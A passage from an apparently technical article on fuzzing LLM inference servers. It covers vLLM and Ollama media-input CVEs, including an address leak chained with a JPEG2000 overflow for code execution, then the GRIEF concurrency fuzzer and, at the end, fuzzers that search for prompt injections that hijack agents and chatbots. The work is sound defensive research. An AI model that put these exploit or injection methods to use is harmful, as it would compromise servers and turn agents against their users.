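The simplest malformed image is one that does not decode. Red Hat's *Bug 2428828 (CVE-2025-15514)* (2026) reports that such files crashed Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. Ollama converted the client's base64 text to bytes and passed them to a native image-decoding function. If that function can't read the data, it returns a null pointer, a memory address that refers to nothing. Ollama tried to use the result without checking for this. The process running the model crashed, and nobody could use the model until someone restarted it. The flaw affected versions from 0.11.5-rc0 to 0.13.5, the current version when Red Hat logged the bug in January 2026.

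A fuzzer could find this quickly if it changes the bytes of the picture before encoding them in base64. If it changes characters in the base64 text instead, some requests will fail as invalid base64 and never reach the image decoder.

Other files decode successfully but expand enormously, or have headers that do not match their contents. By default, vLLM limits each decoded image to 178,956,970 pixels, which would take about 680 MB of memory by vLLM's estimate. Because the limit applies per image, a tester should also send several images just under it in one request.

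A single limit on audio may not be enough. vLLM rejects recordings longer than 600 seconds, but software can calculate the length by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate in the header. A billion samples at the common rate of 48,000 per second last almost six hours and take 4 GB as 32-bit numbers. If the header instead gives a rate of ten million per second, the recording appears to last 100 seconds and passes the check. vLLM therefore also limits the decoded data to 256 MiB. A fuzzer can test any media format in the same way, by changing a number in the header, leaving the data unchanged and monitoring memory use.

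### A video that could run code

Most of the media flaws in vLLM let an attacker stop the server or reach other machines through it. CVE-2026-22778 could let an attacker take over the server itself. It combined a bug that leaked a memory address with one that let a video overwrite memory.

The overwriting bug was a heap overflow. The heap is the memory where a program stores data whose size is known only while the program is running. If a decoder writes more data there than it reserved space for, it overwrites whatever is stored next to that space, which may include the address of a function the program will call later. An attacker who replaces this address can make the program run code of their choosing.

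The attacker needs to know where things are in memory. Modern operating systems place them at random addresses, a defence called address space layout randomization (ASLR), and a wrong guess usually only crashes the program. In vLLM, the attacker could avoid most of the guessing by sending an invalid image. The image library, PIL, raised an error whose message contained a heap address, and vLLM returned that message to the client. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the leak reduced the number of possible guesses from 4 billion to about 8. This is a drop from about 32 bits of randomness to 3.

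The attacker could then send the address of a malicious video. vLLM fetched the video and passed it to OpenCV, an image and video library, which used FFmpeg to decode it. The overflow was in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that some videos use for their frames. This bug has its own identifier, CVE-2025-9951, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* notes that the vLLM attack depends on it.

#### Which servers were exposed

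GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1 as affected, but only if the server ran a model that accepts video. A default installation requires no API key, so anyone who could reach such a server could attack it. Setting a key did not prevent the attack, because the /invocations endpoint, which is outside the /v1 prefix, runs the model without checking the key. Red Hat gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10 and found no workaround that met its standards, so the remedy was to upgrade.

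vLLM's guide still lists /invocations among the endpoints that need no key, as of September 2026. It recommends placing vLLM behind a reverse proxy, a separate server that forwards only requests to endpoints on the operator's list. This would have closed the route around the key, though a customer with a valid key could still have attacked the server through the chat endpoint.

Version 0.14.1 fixed the leak, according to NVD, which links two code changes to the flaw. *CVE-2026-22778*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, adds that the vulnerable copy of FFmpeg was bundled with the OpenCV version vLLM used before the patch. This implies that the fix also moved vLLM to a newer OpenCV. Either fixing the leak or replacing FFmpeg would have made the attack harder, but replacing FFmpeg matters more because an attacker might find another way to learn an address.

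#### What a fuzzer would have to notice

An ordinary fuzzing run could trigger the leak and still record a pass, because the server correctly rejected an invalid image and the leak was in the error message. The oracle therefore has to search error messages for information that should not be there, such as memory addresses and server file paths. Memory addresses are fairly easy to recognise because they have a standard format and usually change when the server restarts.

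The overflow is harder to trigger. A fuzzer that starts from ordinary MP4 files may never produce a JPEG2000 frame, so the seeds should include at least one small file for every codec the decoder supports, even those customers are unlikely to send. Even then, a fuzzer that checks only HTTP replies would miss an overflow that doesn't cause a crash.

### How a single pixel stopped the server

CVE-2026-22773 involves a valid image. Software stores a colour image as an array whose dimensions are height, width and colour channels. Some libraries put the channels last and others put them first, so a colour photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high can have the shape (480, 640, 3) or (3, 480, 640). Code that receives the array can usually tell which layout it has by checking which position holds the 3.

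This fails for very small pictures. A picture of one coloured pixel has the shape (1, 1, 3) with the channels last: height 1, width 1, three channels. With the channels first, the same shape describes a picture with one channel, a height of 1 and a width of 3, which is a grey strip. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) explains that the image processor for Idefics3, a family of VLMs, chose the wrong reading. (The advisory describes the misread picture as having three channels, but the first number in the array is 1.)

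As a result, vLLM expected the picture to consist of 17 patches when there were only 9. The advisory doesn't derive these numbers, but they fit the way such models handle pictures. The processor enlarges a picture, cuts it into square patches and adds one small copy of the whole. Suppose that it makes the longer side four patches long:

1. The real picture is square, so it needs 4 × 4 = 16 patches. With the small copy, that makes 17.
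2. The misread strip is three times as wide as it is high. If it is four patches wide, it is 4/3 of a patch high, which rounds up to 2. It needs 4 × 2 = 8 patches, or 9 with the small copy.

The likely explanation is that one part of the software counted patches for the real square, while another cut up the misread strip.

vLLM then tried to divide the encoded patches among the pictures in the request. The function that does this takes a list of group sizes, which must add up to the number of patches. The list contained a single 17, but there were 9 patches, so the function raised an error. Nothing caught it, and the engine core shut down, which by default stops the service for everyone.

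The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.6.4 until the fix in 0.12.0. OSV's advisory suggests rejecting very small pictures and catching the error from the dividing function. The size check handles this particular picture, but catching the error is more useful because the engine would then keep running after any other mismatch in the patch count. vLLM could also specify the order of the dimensions explicitly, so that the processor doesn't have to infer it.

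Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22773* rates the flaw as Moderate, presumably because it exposes no data. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026), the official record, lists the means of discovery as "UNKNOWN". Any fuzzer that tests boundary values would send this 1×1 picture early, because 1 is the smallest possible width and height. vLLM's pixel limit would not stop it, since the limit only rejects pictures that are too large. Heights of 1 and 3 are also worth combining with larger widths, because they put a plausible number of channels at the front of the array.

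### Embeddings with the wrong shape

Some clients run the image encoder themselves and send the resulting embeddings instead of an image. These requests skip decoding and preprocessing, and any checks in those stages. The embeddings arrive as a tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions.

From version 0.5.5, vLLM's input processor checked only the number of dimensions in a tensor of image embeddings, not their sizes. If a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers and a picture takes up 100 positions, the client should send a tensor of 100 by 4,096. vLLM would also have accepted 100 by 4,095, even though those vectors are too short to fit among the text embeddings. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2025-62372, in which the engine crashed when it tried to copy the vectors into the model's input.

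Models that don't support embeddings as input also crashed, but for a different reason. Their code checked the input and raised an error, but the check ran inside the engine, where an error stops everything. The same check in the API server could have returned a status 400 without affecting other users. A fuzzer should therefore test embeddings against every VLM, including those documented as not accepting them.

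Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw. Before then, operators could require an API key, which helps only if they trust every key holder, or set the permitted number of images, videos and audio clips to zero. According to the advisory, setting these limits to zero turns a VLM into a text model. The flaw's severity rating depends on the scoring method, with a score of 6.5 (medium) under CVSS version 3 and 8.3 (high) under version 4.

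A fuzzer can test embedding inputs by starting with a correct tensor and changing one property at a time: adding or removing a dimension, adding an extra row, removing every row, or making the vectors one number too short. It also needs to test sparse tensors, which list only the nonzero values and give the overall shape separately. A sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes when the server fills in the zeros. vLLM now calculates the full size before expanding a tensor and by default rejects anything over 2 GiB.

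### Placeholder tokens without a picture

A text-only request can also crash the media code. Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* reproduces the advisory for CVE-2026-44222. Pengyu Ding and Ziteng Xu of Ant Group's infrastructure security team reported the vulnerability and demonstrated it on vLLM 0.10.0 with Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL.

The chat template and the processor normally insert the placeholder tokens, but the tokens also have a text form. If a user typed that text into a message, the tokenizer produced the same tokens, and the engine could not identify the user as their source.

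To work out the position of every image token, this model also needs a grid for each picture, which records how many patches the picture has in each direction. The code counted the pictures or videos that the tokens appeared to mark and looked up a grid for each. When a request contained a typed placeholder but no attachment, the count was at least one but the list of grids was empty, so the lookup failed. The client received status 500. In some deployments the worker process also exited, which reduced the service's capacity until somebody restarted the worker.

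Random text is extremely unlikely to contain a placeholder, so the tester has to add the special tokens from the model's tokenizer files to the fuzzer's dictionary. Testing can then start with the nine combinations of zero, one or two typed placeholders and zero, one or two attached pictures. The template supplies the correct placeholders by itself, so the three combinations with nothing typed are ordinary requests, and the other six contain too many placeholders. Another useful test is to type an image placeholder and attach a video. A fuzzer that attaches a file to every request would miss the case in the advisory.

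This flaw resembles prompt injection because user text acts as a control signal, but it is much easier to fix. The server can encode user text so that it never produces special tokens, or check that the number of placeholders matches the number of attachments before the request reaches the engine.

### Fuzzing over HTTP and fuzzing a parser directly

Testing the image decoder alone would not reveal the single-pixel crash, because the image is valid and the error was in later code that miscounted the patches. Testers can find this flaw, and others like the one involving typed placeholders, by sending complete requests to a running server. They can also call the preprocessing code directly and check that the numbers of placeholders, patches and embeddings match, which is faster and often needs no GPU.

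The JPEG2000 overflow is better suited to direct fuzzing. The tester writes a harness, a short program that passes each generated input straight to the decoder, and compiles both with AddressSanitizer. The test then stops on an overflow even if it would not otherwise cause a crash. Because inputs don't go through a web server or a model, a harness can often run thousands of tests per second, and code coverage can guide the fuzzer into rare formats.

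However, a harness can produce inputs that the real server would have rejected earlier, so each crash needs a second test over HTTP to see whether a client can cause it.

#### A harness for part of llama.cpp

OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, includes harnesses for llama.cpp. Rohlf (2025), in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, found that none of them covered the component that lets llama.cpp spread its calculations over several machines. This component receives tensors over a network, much like an endpoint that accepts embeddings.

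Rohlf's harness creates a pair of connected sockets inside one process. It writes a valid greeting and then the fuzzer's data to one end, and gives the other end to the server's normal message loop. The server code runs almost unchanged without a real network, and libFuzzer, a widely used greybox fuzzer, can track which branches the code takes.

The harness crashed immediately and kept crashing for uninteresting reasons. Many commands used a memory buffer that an earlier command should have created, so the server dereferenced a null pointer when the fuzzer sent them in the wrong order. Other messages began with a length that the server used to reserve memory without checking it, so a huge value caused an out-of-memory error. Rohlf submitted a fix for the null pointers and suggested capping the lengths, even at values too low for real use, so that the fuzzer could reach deeper code.

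Rohlf found a more serious problem by reading the code. The server sent clients raw memory addresses as buffer names, which could defeat ASLR in the same way as vLLM's error message. The fuzzer would not have flagged this, because sending an address does not cause a crash. OpenAI's o4-mini, which Rohlf used to speed up the work, also missed it. The maintainers already warned users that the server was insecure, and at the time they had stopped issuing advisories for it.

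#### Inference servers at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks on previously unknown flaws, added a category for AI software at its Berlin event in 2025. In *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, Ventuzelo and Benazzouz describe how their company, FuzzingLabs, prepared for it. Their account is one of the few that credit fuzzing with finding a particular flaw in an inference server.

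Four weeks before the contest, the team fuzzed Ollama with malformed model files and found a heap overflow. Ollama's Go code accepted text fields of any length from the file, and its C++ code then copied the text into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. Two weeks before the contest, when the team was close to a working attack, Ollama's developers removed the bug in a large rewrite, apparently without announcing it. An attacker would have had to get the server to load a malicious model, which is harder than sending a picture to a chat endpoint, but the same mistake can easily happen in media code.

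FuzzingLabs also examined Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. Deeply nested JSON crashed several of its endpoints, and a malicious model file could make the server leak memory addresses. The team used a simpler attack in Berlin. Triton inserted a model's name into a system command without checking it, so a specially written name could run other commands. A fuzzer might well generate such a name, but its oracle would have to detect that a command had run, because the server might not crash. NVIDIA already knew about the flaw, so the team received a reduced prize of $15,000. NVIDIA released the fix in September 2025.

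Seven teams or individuals attacked Triton that year. One succeeded with a new flaw, four used flaws that NVIDIA already knew about, and two failed. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day One Results* (2025), by the organiser, Zero Day Initiative, lists one of the four known flaws as not yet patched. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz attribute the overlap to an audit before the event, in which four NVIDIA engineers found more than 20 bugs in Triton and another product. Several groups had evidently found some of the same bugs independently, which suggests that these were not very hard to find.

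Nobody attacked Ollama at the Pwn2Own contest in 2025. Trend Micro, whose Zero Day Initiative runs the contest, considers Ollama an awkward target because it changes so often, which matches FuzzingLabs' experience. In May 2026, contestants attacked it, along with LM Studio, another program for running models locally, and LiteLLM, which forwards requests to different models. OpenNET's *На соревновании Pwn2Own в Берлине продемонстрированы взломы RHEL, Windows 11 и AI-агентов* (2026) lists one successful attack on Ollama, two on LM Studio and three on LiteLLM. STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) describes one of the attacks on LM Studio, in which the company's researchers combined five bugs, including an SSRF flaw and a code injection flaw.

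## Testing many overlapping requests

Most of the flaws described so far begin with one unusual request, so a tester can look for them one request at a time. But a busy serving engine handles many requests at once, and some of its bugs appear only when ordinary requests from different clients overlap.

### How valid requests interfere with each other

A GPU is most efficient when it works on many requests together, so the engine groups them into a batch and computes the next token for all of them in one step. New requests join the batch as others finish. All of them share a scheduler, memory and the loop that drives the engine, so a mistake in handling one request can affect the rest.

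The engine divides the KV cache into blocks and keeps a table in which each row lists the blocks belonging to one running request. When a request finishes, another can take over its row. *Zero block_table row tail to fix concurrent variable-length prefill non-determinism*, a fix that parasol-aser proposed for vLLM in April 2026, describes how this reuse could go wrong. vLLM wrote the new request's block numbers at the start of the row but did not clear the rest. If a short request followed a long one, some old numbers remained, and code that read past the new ones could pick up blocks that now held another client's data. parasol-aser offers this as the explanation for a bug report in which the same overlapping requests, with all randomness turned off, produced up to seven different outputs in 20 runs.

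Engines also share cache blocks on purpose. If two prompts begin with the same text, such as an operator's rules, the engine can compute the results for that text once and use them for both. It then has to keep the shared blocks until neither request needs them.

A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular purpose. One server can offer each customer a different adapter on the same base model, but only a limited number fit into a batch, so the scheduler also needs an accurate record of which adapters are loaded.

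Cancellations can also cause errors, because the engine has to clean up after one request while the rest of the batch continues. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54234* describes how a sequence of generation and cancellation requests could crash vLLM. The flaw was in speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. vLLM could select a token number just past the end of the model's vocabulary. A later step turned this number into −1 and wrote it into the draft model's input.

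### How often engines fail without crashing

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They took the bugs from reports that developers had closed by 1 December 2024. A few bugs had more than one symptom, so the symptoms add up to 932:

| Symptom | All phases | Inference and serving only |
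|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 363 |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 121 |
| A feature fails but the engine keeps running | 107 | 93 |
| Abnormal speed or resource use | 53 | 53 |
| Hang | 35 | 30 |
| Internal error with no visible sign | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 932 | 664 |

Crashes account for 65% of all symptoms, but that figure includes failed installations and model file conversions. In the inference and serving phase, which is the part an endpoint fuzzer tests, 45% of symptoms are not crashes.

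The study also suggests what a fuzzer could check instead. In 102 of the cases with unexpected output, the generated text itself was wrong. It contained garbled characters in 37 cases, made no sense in 20, differed between set-ups that should have agreed in 17, had an abnormal length in 15 and repeated itself in 13. A program can detect garbled characters, endless replies and repetition without knowing the right answer, but these checks would miss a fluent reply with one wrong number.

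Liu and colleagues count about 1,050 bug causes, of which only 39 involve concurrency and 11 involve cache management. In one of the concurrency bugs, all of llama.cpp's workers shared a variable used for choosing tokens, so requests altered each other's state. The true share of such bugs is probably higher, because a user who gets a slightly wrong answer due to someone else's request has little reason to suspect the engine, and developers are less likely to resolve a report they can't reproduce.

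### Request traces as test inputs

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a fuzzer called GRIEF (Greybox Inference Engine Fuzzer) to look for these bugs. Instead of a single request, GRIEF mutates a trace, which is a timed list of everything that several clients do. A very short trace might look like this:

| Time | Event | Request | Prompt family |
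|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | send | 1 | A |
| 5 ms | send | 2 | B |
| 40 ms | cancel | 1 | |
| 60 ms | send | 3 | A |

Each request has a number, so that a later event can cancel it, and a prompt family, which identifies its text. Requests 1 and 3 are both in family A, so they contain exactly the same prompt. If request 3 gets a different answer from the one family A normally gets, the prompt cannot be the reason.

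GRIEF writes the prompts itself. Prompts of the same shape begin with the same text, and their endings depend on the family. This lets GRIEF control which requests can share cached results and which should produce the same output.

GRIEF can change a trace in three ways:

- Timing mutations keep the events but move them. If request 3 starts at 30 ms instead of 60, it overlaps with request 1 before the cancellation.
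- Event mutations add, remove or change events. GRIEF could delete the cancellation, or replace it with a client that simply disconnects.
- Splicing joins parts of different traces. GRIEF adjusts the times, gives the requests new numbers and removes any cancellation whose request is no longer in the trace.

GRIEF runs the new trace on a live server and records latency, the outcome of each request, resource use and KV cache events. It keeps traces that cause anomalies or put the server under unusual pressure and uses them as seeds. It can also use this feedback to choose what to splice. For example, it can take the part of one trace that fills the cache and follow it with the busiest part of another. This makes the engine more likely to discard cached blocks just as other requests try to reuse them.

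### Telling a bug from noise

After each run, GRIEF checks for visible problems, including requests that time out, a stalled scheduler, a much longer wait for the first token, corrupted output and cache memory that the engine never frees. When it finds one, it queues the trace for confirmation before reporting a bug, because a busy server can be briefly slow without having a bug.

Differences in output are particularly hard to judge because an engine can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always chooses the most likely token. Computers round the results of calculations with fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An engine may use a different order when the batch size changes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the engine chooses, and all the later text depends on that choice.

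To rule out this explanation, GRIEF replays the trace in isolation, with randomness turned off, and asks the engine to report token probabilities. If the output is the same as before, GRIEF dismisses the case. Otherwise it finds the first position *p* at which the two outputs differ. It compares the tokens there using *L*ₚ, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token during the replay:

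Δ = *L*ₚ(token in the replay) − *L*ₚ(token in the original run)

GRIEF classifies the difference as noise if the original token is among the *N* most likely tokens in the replay and Δ is smaller than a tolerance ε. If either condition fails, it treats the difference as a real fault.

Suppose that *N* is 5 and ε is 0.5, and that a model reading the bakery's price list originally gave the price of a rye loaf as 3 euros but gave 4 in the replay. Both tokens are among the five most likely. With invented probabilities, the rule could give either result:

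| Probability of "4" in the replay | Probability of "3" in the replay | Δ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 44% | −0.73 − (−0.82) = 0.09 | noise |
| 97% | 0.4% | −0.03 − (−5.52) = 5.49 | real fault |

In the first row, the two tokens were almost equally probable, so rounding could have changed which one was selected. Rounding is very unlikely to explain the change in the second row. With an ε of 0.5, GRIEF accepts the original token as a near-tie if its probability was more than about 61% of the other token's.

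The rule depends only on the first difference, which may not be the important one. If a cache error first replaces a word with a synonym and only later changes a price, GRIEF would classify the error as noise. Zhao and colleagues chose a cautious rule because they wanted to send developers only bugs they could reproduce.

For stronger evidence, GRIEF can track individual cache blocks through a separate stream of events from the engine. It looks for blocks that the engine reuses across different LoRA adapters, blocks whose identifying hash does not match their content, and blocks that differ between runs of the same trace. This can reveal a fault before any reply is visibly wrong. GRIEF reports such a finding only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the repeated runs, rounded up, such as four runs out of five.

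### The campaigns on vLLM and SGLang

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on vLLM and eight on SGLang, using a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to keep the tests fast. Their table of findings lists:

| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or poor isolation between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Performance | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
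| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 13 findings, but the paper's abstract reports 15, and the University of Maryland's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, published in July 2026, reports 16. Neither account explains the differences. The table may leave out two findings, and the researchers may have found another after May. According to both accounts, developers confirmed 10 findings, so this is the safest figure to use. The number of CVEs rose from two in the paper to four in the university's account.

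The university also reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. That would be much more serious than a wrong answer, but none of the three cases the paper examines in detail shows it. The paper was still under review in July.

#### A wrong sum

For the first case, Zhao and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and arithmetic problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, then alongside an ordinary request, then alongside one that triggered the suspected bug. They repeated each condition ten times.

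In one problem, Laurel gets 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The correct answer is 24 + 48 + 15 = 87, and the model gave it every time when the problem ran alone. When the problem ran alongside the trigger, the model answered 63 every time because it left out the first 24. The reply was fluent, and the server reported no error.

A second example is less clear. The model reached the correct answer, 20, but kept rechecking it until the reply was cut off. The researchers' script took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer, although the model had never reached that conclusion.

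Zhao and colleagues blame stale data in the KV cache and cite CVE-2026-7141, which covers vLLM up to version 0.19.0. But GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, marks the CVE as disputed in a record updated on 25 August. According to the record, a proposed patch did not fix the problem, and a third party suggested that rounding in differently shaped batches could explain it. VulDB, another vulnerability database, assigned the CVE, so its existence alone does not show that vLLM's developers agree the flaw is real.

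The experiment doesn't settle the dispute. The answers stayed correct alongside an ordinary request, which is evidence against rounding, but that request may have produced a different batch shape from the trigger. The researchers also replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, and the wrong outputs remained identical. They reasonably conclude that the trigger was not passing instructions or text to the victim. However, rounding could produce the same result, since it depends on the shape of the batch and not on its text.

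The printed replies are also consistent with this explanation. The correct and incorrect solutions to Laurel's problem are identical until one has "24 times 2" where the other has "24 multiplied by 2". The model may well have assigned those wordings nearly equal probability, in which case GRIEF's own rule would have classed the difference as noise. The paper's summary describes the wrong value in this example, 63, as copied from another request, but it is the sum of 48 and 15.

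vLLM has a setting that makes its results independent of the batch. If the answer were still 63 with this setting on, rounding would be an unlikely cause. Zhao and colleagues do not report trying it. In the bug that parasol-aser describes, the setting did not help, so rounding probably doesn't explain every failure of this type in vLLM. Even if it explains this one, another client's traffic still changed a correct answer into a wrong one, though no private data would have crossed between them.

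The public severity scores differ, so they do not resolve the question either. The CVSS version 4 score is 6.3 in GCVE's record and 2.9 in OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7141* rates the flaw as Moderate and mentions possible information disclosure, but not the dispute. Red Hat has deferred a fix for the vLLM packages in OpenShift AI, its platform for running models.

#### One client that blocked eight others

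The second case is easier to interpret, because the effect was enormous and ended when the cause did. Eight clients sent ordinary requests to a vLLM server. Another client then repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, waiting for each to finish before sending the next. Zhao and colleagues measured how long the eight victims waited for the first token of each reply:

| | Before | During 47 minutes of interference | After |
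|---|---|---|---|
| Victim requests | 3,618 completed | 16 received a first token | 3,552 completed |
| Median wait | 12.1 ms | 18.8 s | 12.2 ms |
| 99th percentile | 26.8 ms | 30.7 s | 23.4 ms |

The median wait rose by a factor of about 1,550. (The paper gives 1,361, which does not match its own medians.) This median understates the harm because it includes only the 16 requests that made any progress. After those, the victims received no more first tokens until the interference stopped.

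The delays here came mainly from the CPU, rather than from a long request occupying the GPU. When the researchers traced an equivalent run, they found gaps in which the GPU was idle. The interfering request increased the CPU work for each token, and the operating system repeatedly paused the engine's main loop. Since that loop drives every request, all the victim requests stopped together. A fairer scheduler inside the engine would not have helped while the loop was paused.

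A limit on simultaneous requests per client would not have helped either, because the attacker never had more than one running. An operator who knew which request parameters create the extra work could restrict those instead, but Zhao and colleagues do not name them, to avoid publishing a usable attack.

A fuzzer that sends an ordinary request after each test to check whether the server still works would also miss this bug, because the server has recovered by then. To detect it, the fuzzer has to keep other clients active during the test and measure their delays.

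#### A delayed crash in SGLang

GRIEF found the third bug in about two minutes, after fewer than 200 traces. The trace that exposed it contains 53 events, and replaying it crashes a fresh SGLang server in about ten seconds.

The crash requires four conditions at the same time: a nearly full KV cache, prompts of very different lengths, requests for the base model and two LoRA adapters, and a rapid burst of requests for one of the adapters. SGLang handles each condition correctly on its own, but together they cause the scheduler's record of active adapters to differ from the set that is loaded. The scheduler then builds a batch that exceeds the adapter limit, an internal check fails, and the server process stops.

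The server can keep answering other requests for a short time between the mistake and the crash, so its log shows normal activity just before the failure. A developer who looked only at the last request would probably investigate the wrong one. GRIEF saves the whole trace with its timing, so the developer can replay it and remove events until only those needed to reproduce the crash remain.

### Gaps in the evidence

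Zhao and colleagues do not compare GRIEF with a simpler tool, such as one that sends random bursts of valid requests, so it is unclear how much GRIEF's feedback and directed splicing contribute. The SGLang crash appeared so quickly that random traffic might have triggered it too. Turning off GRIEF's features one at a time, as Atlidakis and colleagues did with RESTler, would help show how much each one contributes.

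The results come from two engines, and the fuzzing used only one very small model. A small model is enough to find scheduler bugs, but it shows less about how often users of a large commercial service would see corrupted answers, since such a service may run across many machines, isolate its customers from each other or limit what they can request. The paper also does not give the share of arithmetic problems that the first bug affected. Outsiders cannot easily check most of the findings because the researchers withheld the exact triggers.

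*Fracture*, a small open-source project by botirk38, changes the engine's internal state directly. It takes a snapshot of the engine, alters its cache tables or scheduler queues, and checks what breaks. This could reach rare states much faster than sending requests, but some of those states may be impossible in practice, so each failure would need a second test through the endpoint, as with a decoder harness. The project's description lists known bugs in vLLM and SGLang as examples of what it targets but does not report finding new ones.

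GRIEF's published tests use only text. The paper's suggestions for extending it include tool calls and distributed servers, but not images or video. These would give a trace fuzzer several more things to vary. For example, one client could cancel a request while the server is still encoding its image, just as another client submits the same image and tries to reuse the cached result.

Prefix sharing also becomes riskier with pictures. Two clients might ask the same question about different photographs of the same size. Their text and placeholder tokens would be identical, so an engine that compared only tokens would treat the prompts as the same and could answer the second client using the first client's photograph. The engine has to compare the pictures' content too. A tester could check this by sending two overlapping requests with the same text but different pictures, chosen so that the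 answers differ and are easy to recognise, such as two price lists that differ only in the price of a rye loaf.

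## Searching for prompt injections in text

A fuzzer can search for prompt injections with the same loop it uses for software bugs, but the seeds, mutations, feedback and oracle have to suit natural language.

The seeds are injections that people have already used against models. Flipping bits or deleting characters would mostly turn them into nonsense, so the fuzzer rewrites them instead. Sometimes it follows fixed rules, such as translating the text or moving it into a different template. More often, it uses a second language model to shorten the text, rephrase it or combine it with another injection.

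Giving the fuzzer useful feedback is harder. Suppose a bakery's assistant reads suppliers' emails and can place orders, and an attacker sends an email to make it order 500 kilos of flour. The assistant might ignore the email, warn the baker, look up the price of flour without ordering any, or place the order. Only the last is a success, but the price lookup suggests the attack is partly working. A fuzzer that records only success or failure treats the first three outcomes alike, so if almost every attack fails, it has little information for choosing what to try next.

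Each test also takes longer. A tester looking for scheduler bugs can load a tiny model to save time, but a tester looking for prompt injections has to run the model being tested.

### Three fuzzers from 2024 and 2025

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) used direct prompt injections to attack chatbots instructed to keep an access code secret or to withhold the phrase "Access Granted".

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) addresses indirect injection against agents, which are programs in which a language model decides which tools to call, such as a search engine or an email account, to carry out a user's task. The injection might be in an email or a product review.

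*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) describes a fuzzer for assistants that read and click on web pages. The fuzzer opens each generated page in a real browser tab, so the assistant receives the page's hidden text, comments and scripts as it would on an ordinary site.

| | PromptFuzz | AgentVigil | In-browser fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
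| Target | GPT-3.5-turbo with defensive instructions | agents running on o3-mini and GPT-4o | a simulated browser assistant |
| Seeds | 80 human-written attacks for each of two goals | templates from people, websites and earlier research | 248 page templates |
| Seed selection | a trial round, then a tree search | a tree search | 30% at random, 70% by past success and then rewritten |
| Mutation | five kinds of rewriting by GPT-3.5-turbo, with examples | the same five kinds by GPT-4o-mini | a model rewrites the page after reading recent results |
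| Feedback | share of defences beaten | share of tasks hijacked, plus a bonus for new ones | whether the assistant clicked a planted link, plus its replies and browser logs |
| Budget | up to 150,000 queries per goal, about $30 | 30 new prompts on one benchmark, 100 on another | 100 pages per generating model |

Newer models have superseded all the target models in the table, so the success rates below are historical. The search methods have aged better.

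### Choosing which prompt to rewrite

A fuzzer with a limited number of queries must choose between rewriting a prompt that already works fairly well and trying one that has hardly been tested. PromptFuzz starts with a trial round in which it rewrites each of the 80 seed prompts in five ways and tests the results on 50 defences, which takes 20,000 queries. It then keeps the 50 best seeds and favours the kinds of rewriting that worked most often. It also saves successful rewrites and later gives the rewriting model the three most relevant ones as examples.

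In the main stage, PromptFuzz tests each new prompt against up to 150 other defences, so a budget of 150,000 queries is enough to fully test about 1,000 prompts. It saves some queries by dropping weak prompts early. If the best prompt so far beats 90 of the 150 defences, the fuzzer drops a new prompt once it can no longer beat half that number, 45. It also doesn't use dropped prompts as seeds.

Early dropping seems to do more than save queries. When Yu and colleagues turned it off, the best prompt for forcing out the phrase beat 41% of the defences instead of 75%. They attribute this to the tree search, which gives every new prompt a high priority at first, so weak prompts crowd out promising ones. Skipping the seed ranking had about the same effect. For extracting the access code, though, each change reduced the figure by only four to six percentage points.

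The tree records which prompt each rewrite came from. To choose the next prompt, AgentVigil uses a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form gives each prompt this score:

average result + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of tries so far and *n* is the number that used this prompt. Suppose prompt A has averaged 50% over 20 tries and prompt B 35% over two. A scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06 and B scores 0.35 + 1.76 = 2.11, so the fuzzer picks B, because an average over two tries is very uncertain. If B still averages 35% after 20 tries, it scores 0.96 against A's 1.11, and the fuzzer returns to A.

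AgentVigil also gives a prompt a bonus when it hijacks a task that no earlier prompt could. This bonus serves the same purpose as code coverage in ordinary fuzzing. A prompt that rarely works but succeeds on a new task may be a more useful seed than another variant of the current best prompt.

The in-browser fuzzer has no tree and chooses templates by weight. With Cohen's settings and equal starting weights, a template that has always worked is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one that never has. The fuzzer relies more on the feedback it gives the generating model, which receives the results of the last five attempts. In Cohen's example, an assistant replies that it cannot find the element it was told to click. The attempt failed, but the reply shows that the assistant accepted the instruction and that the problem was in the page.

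### What the searches found

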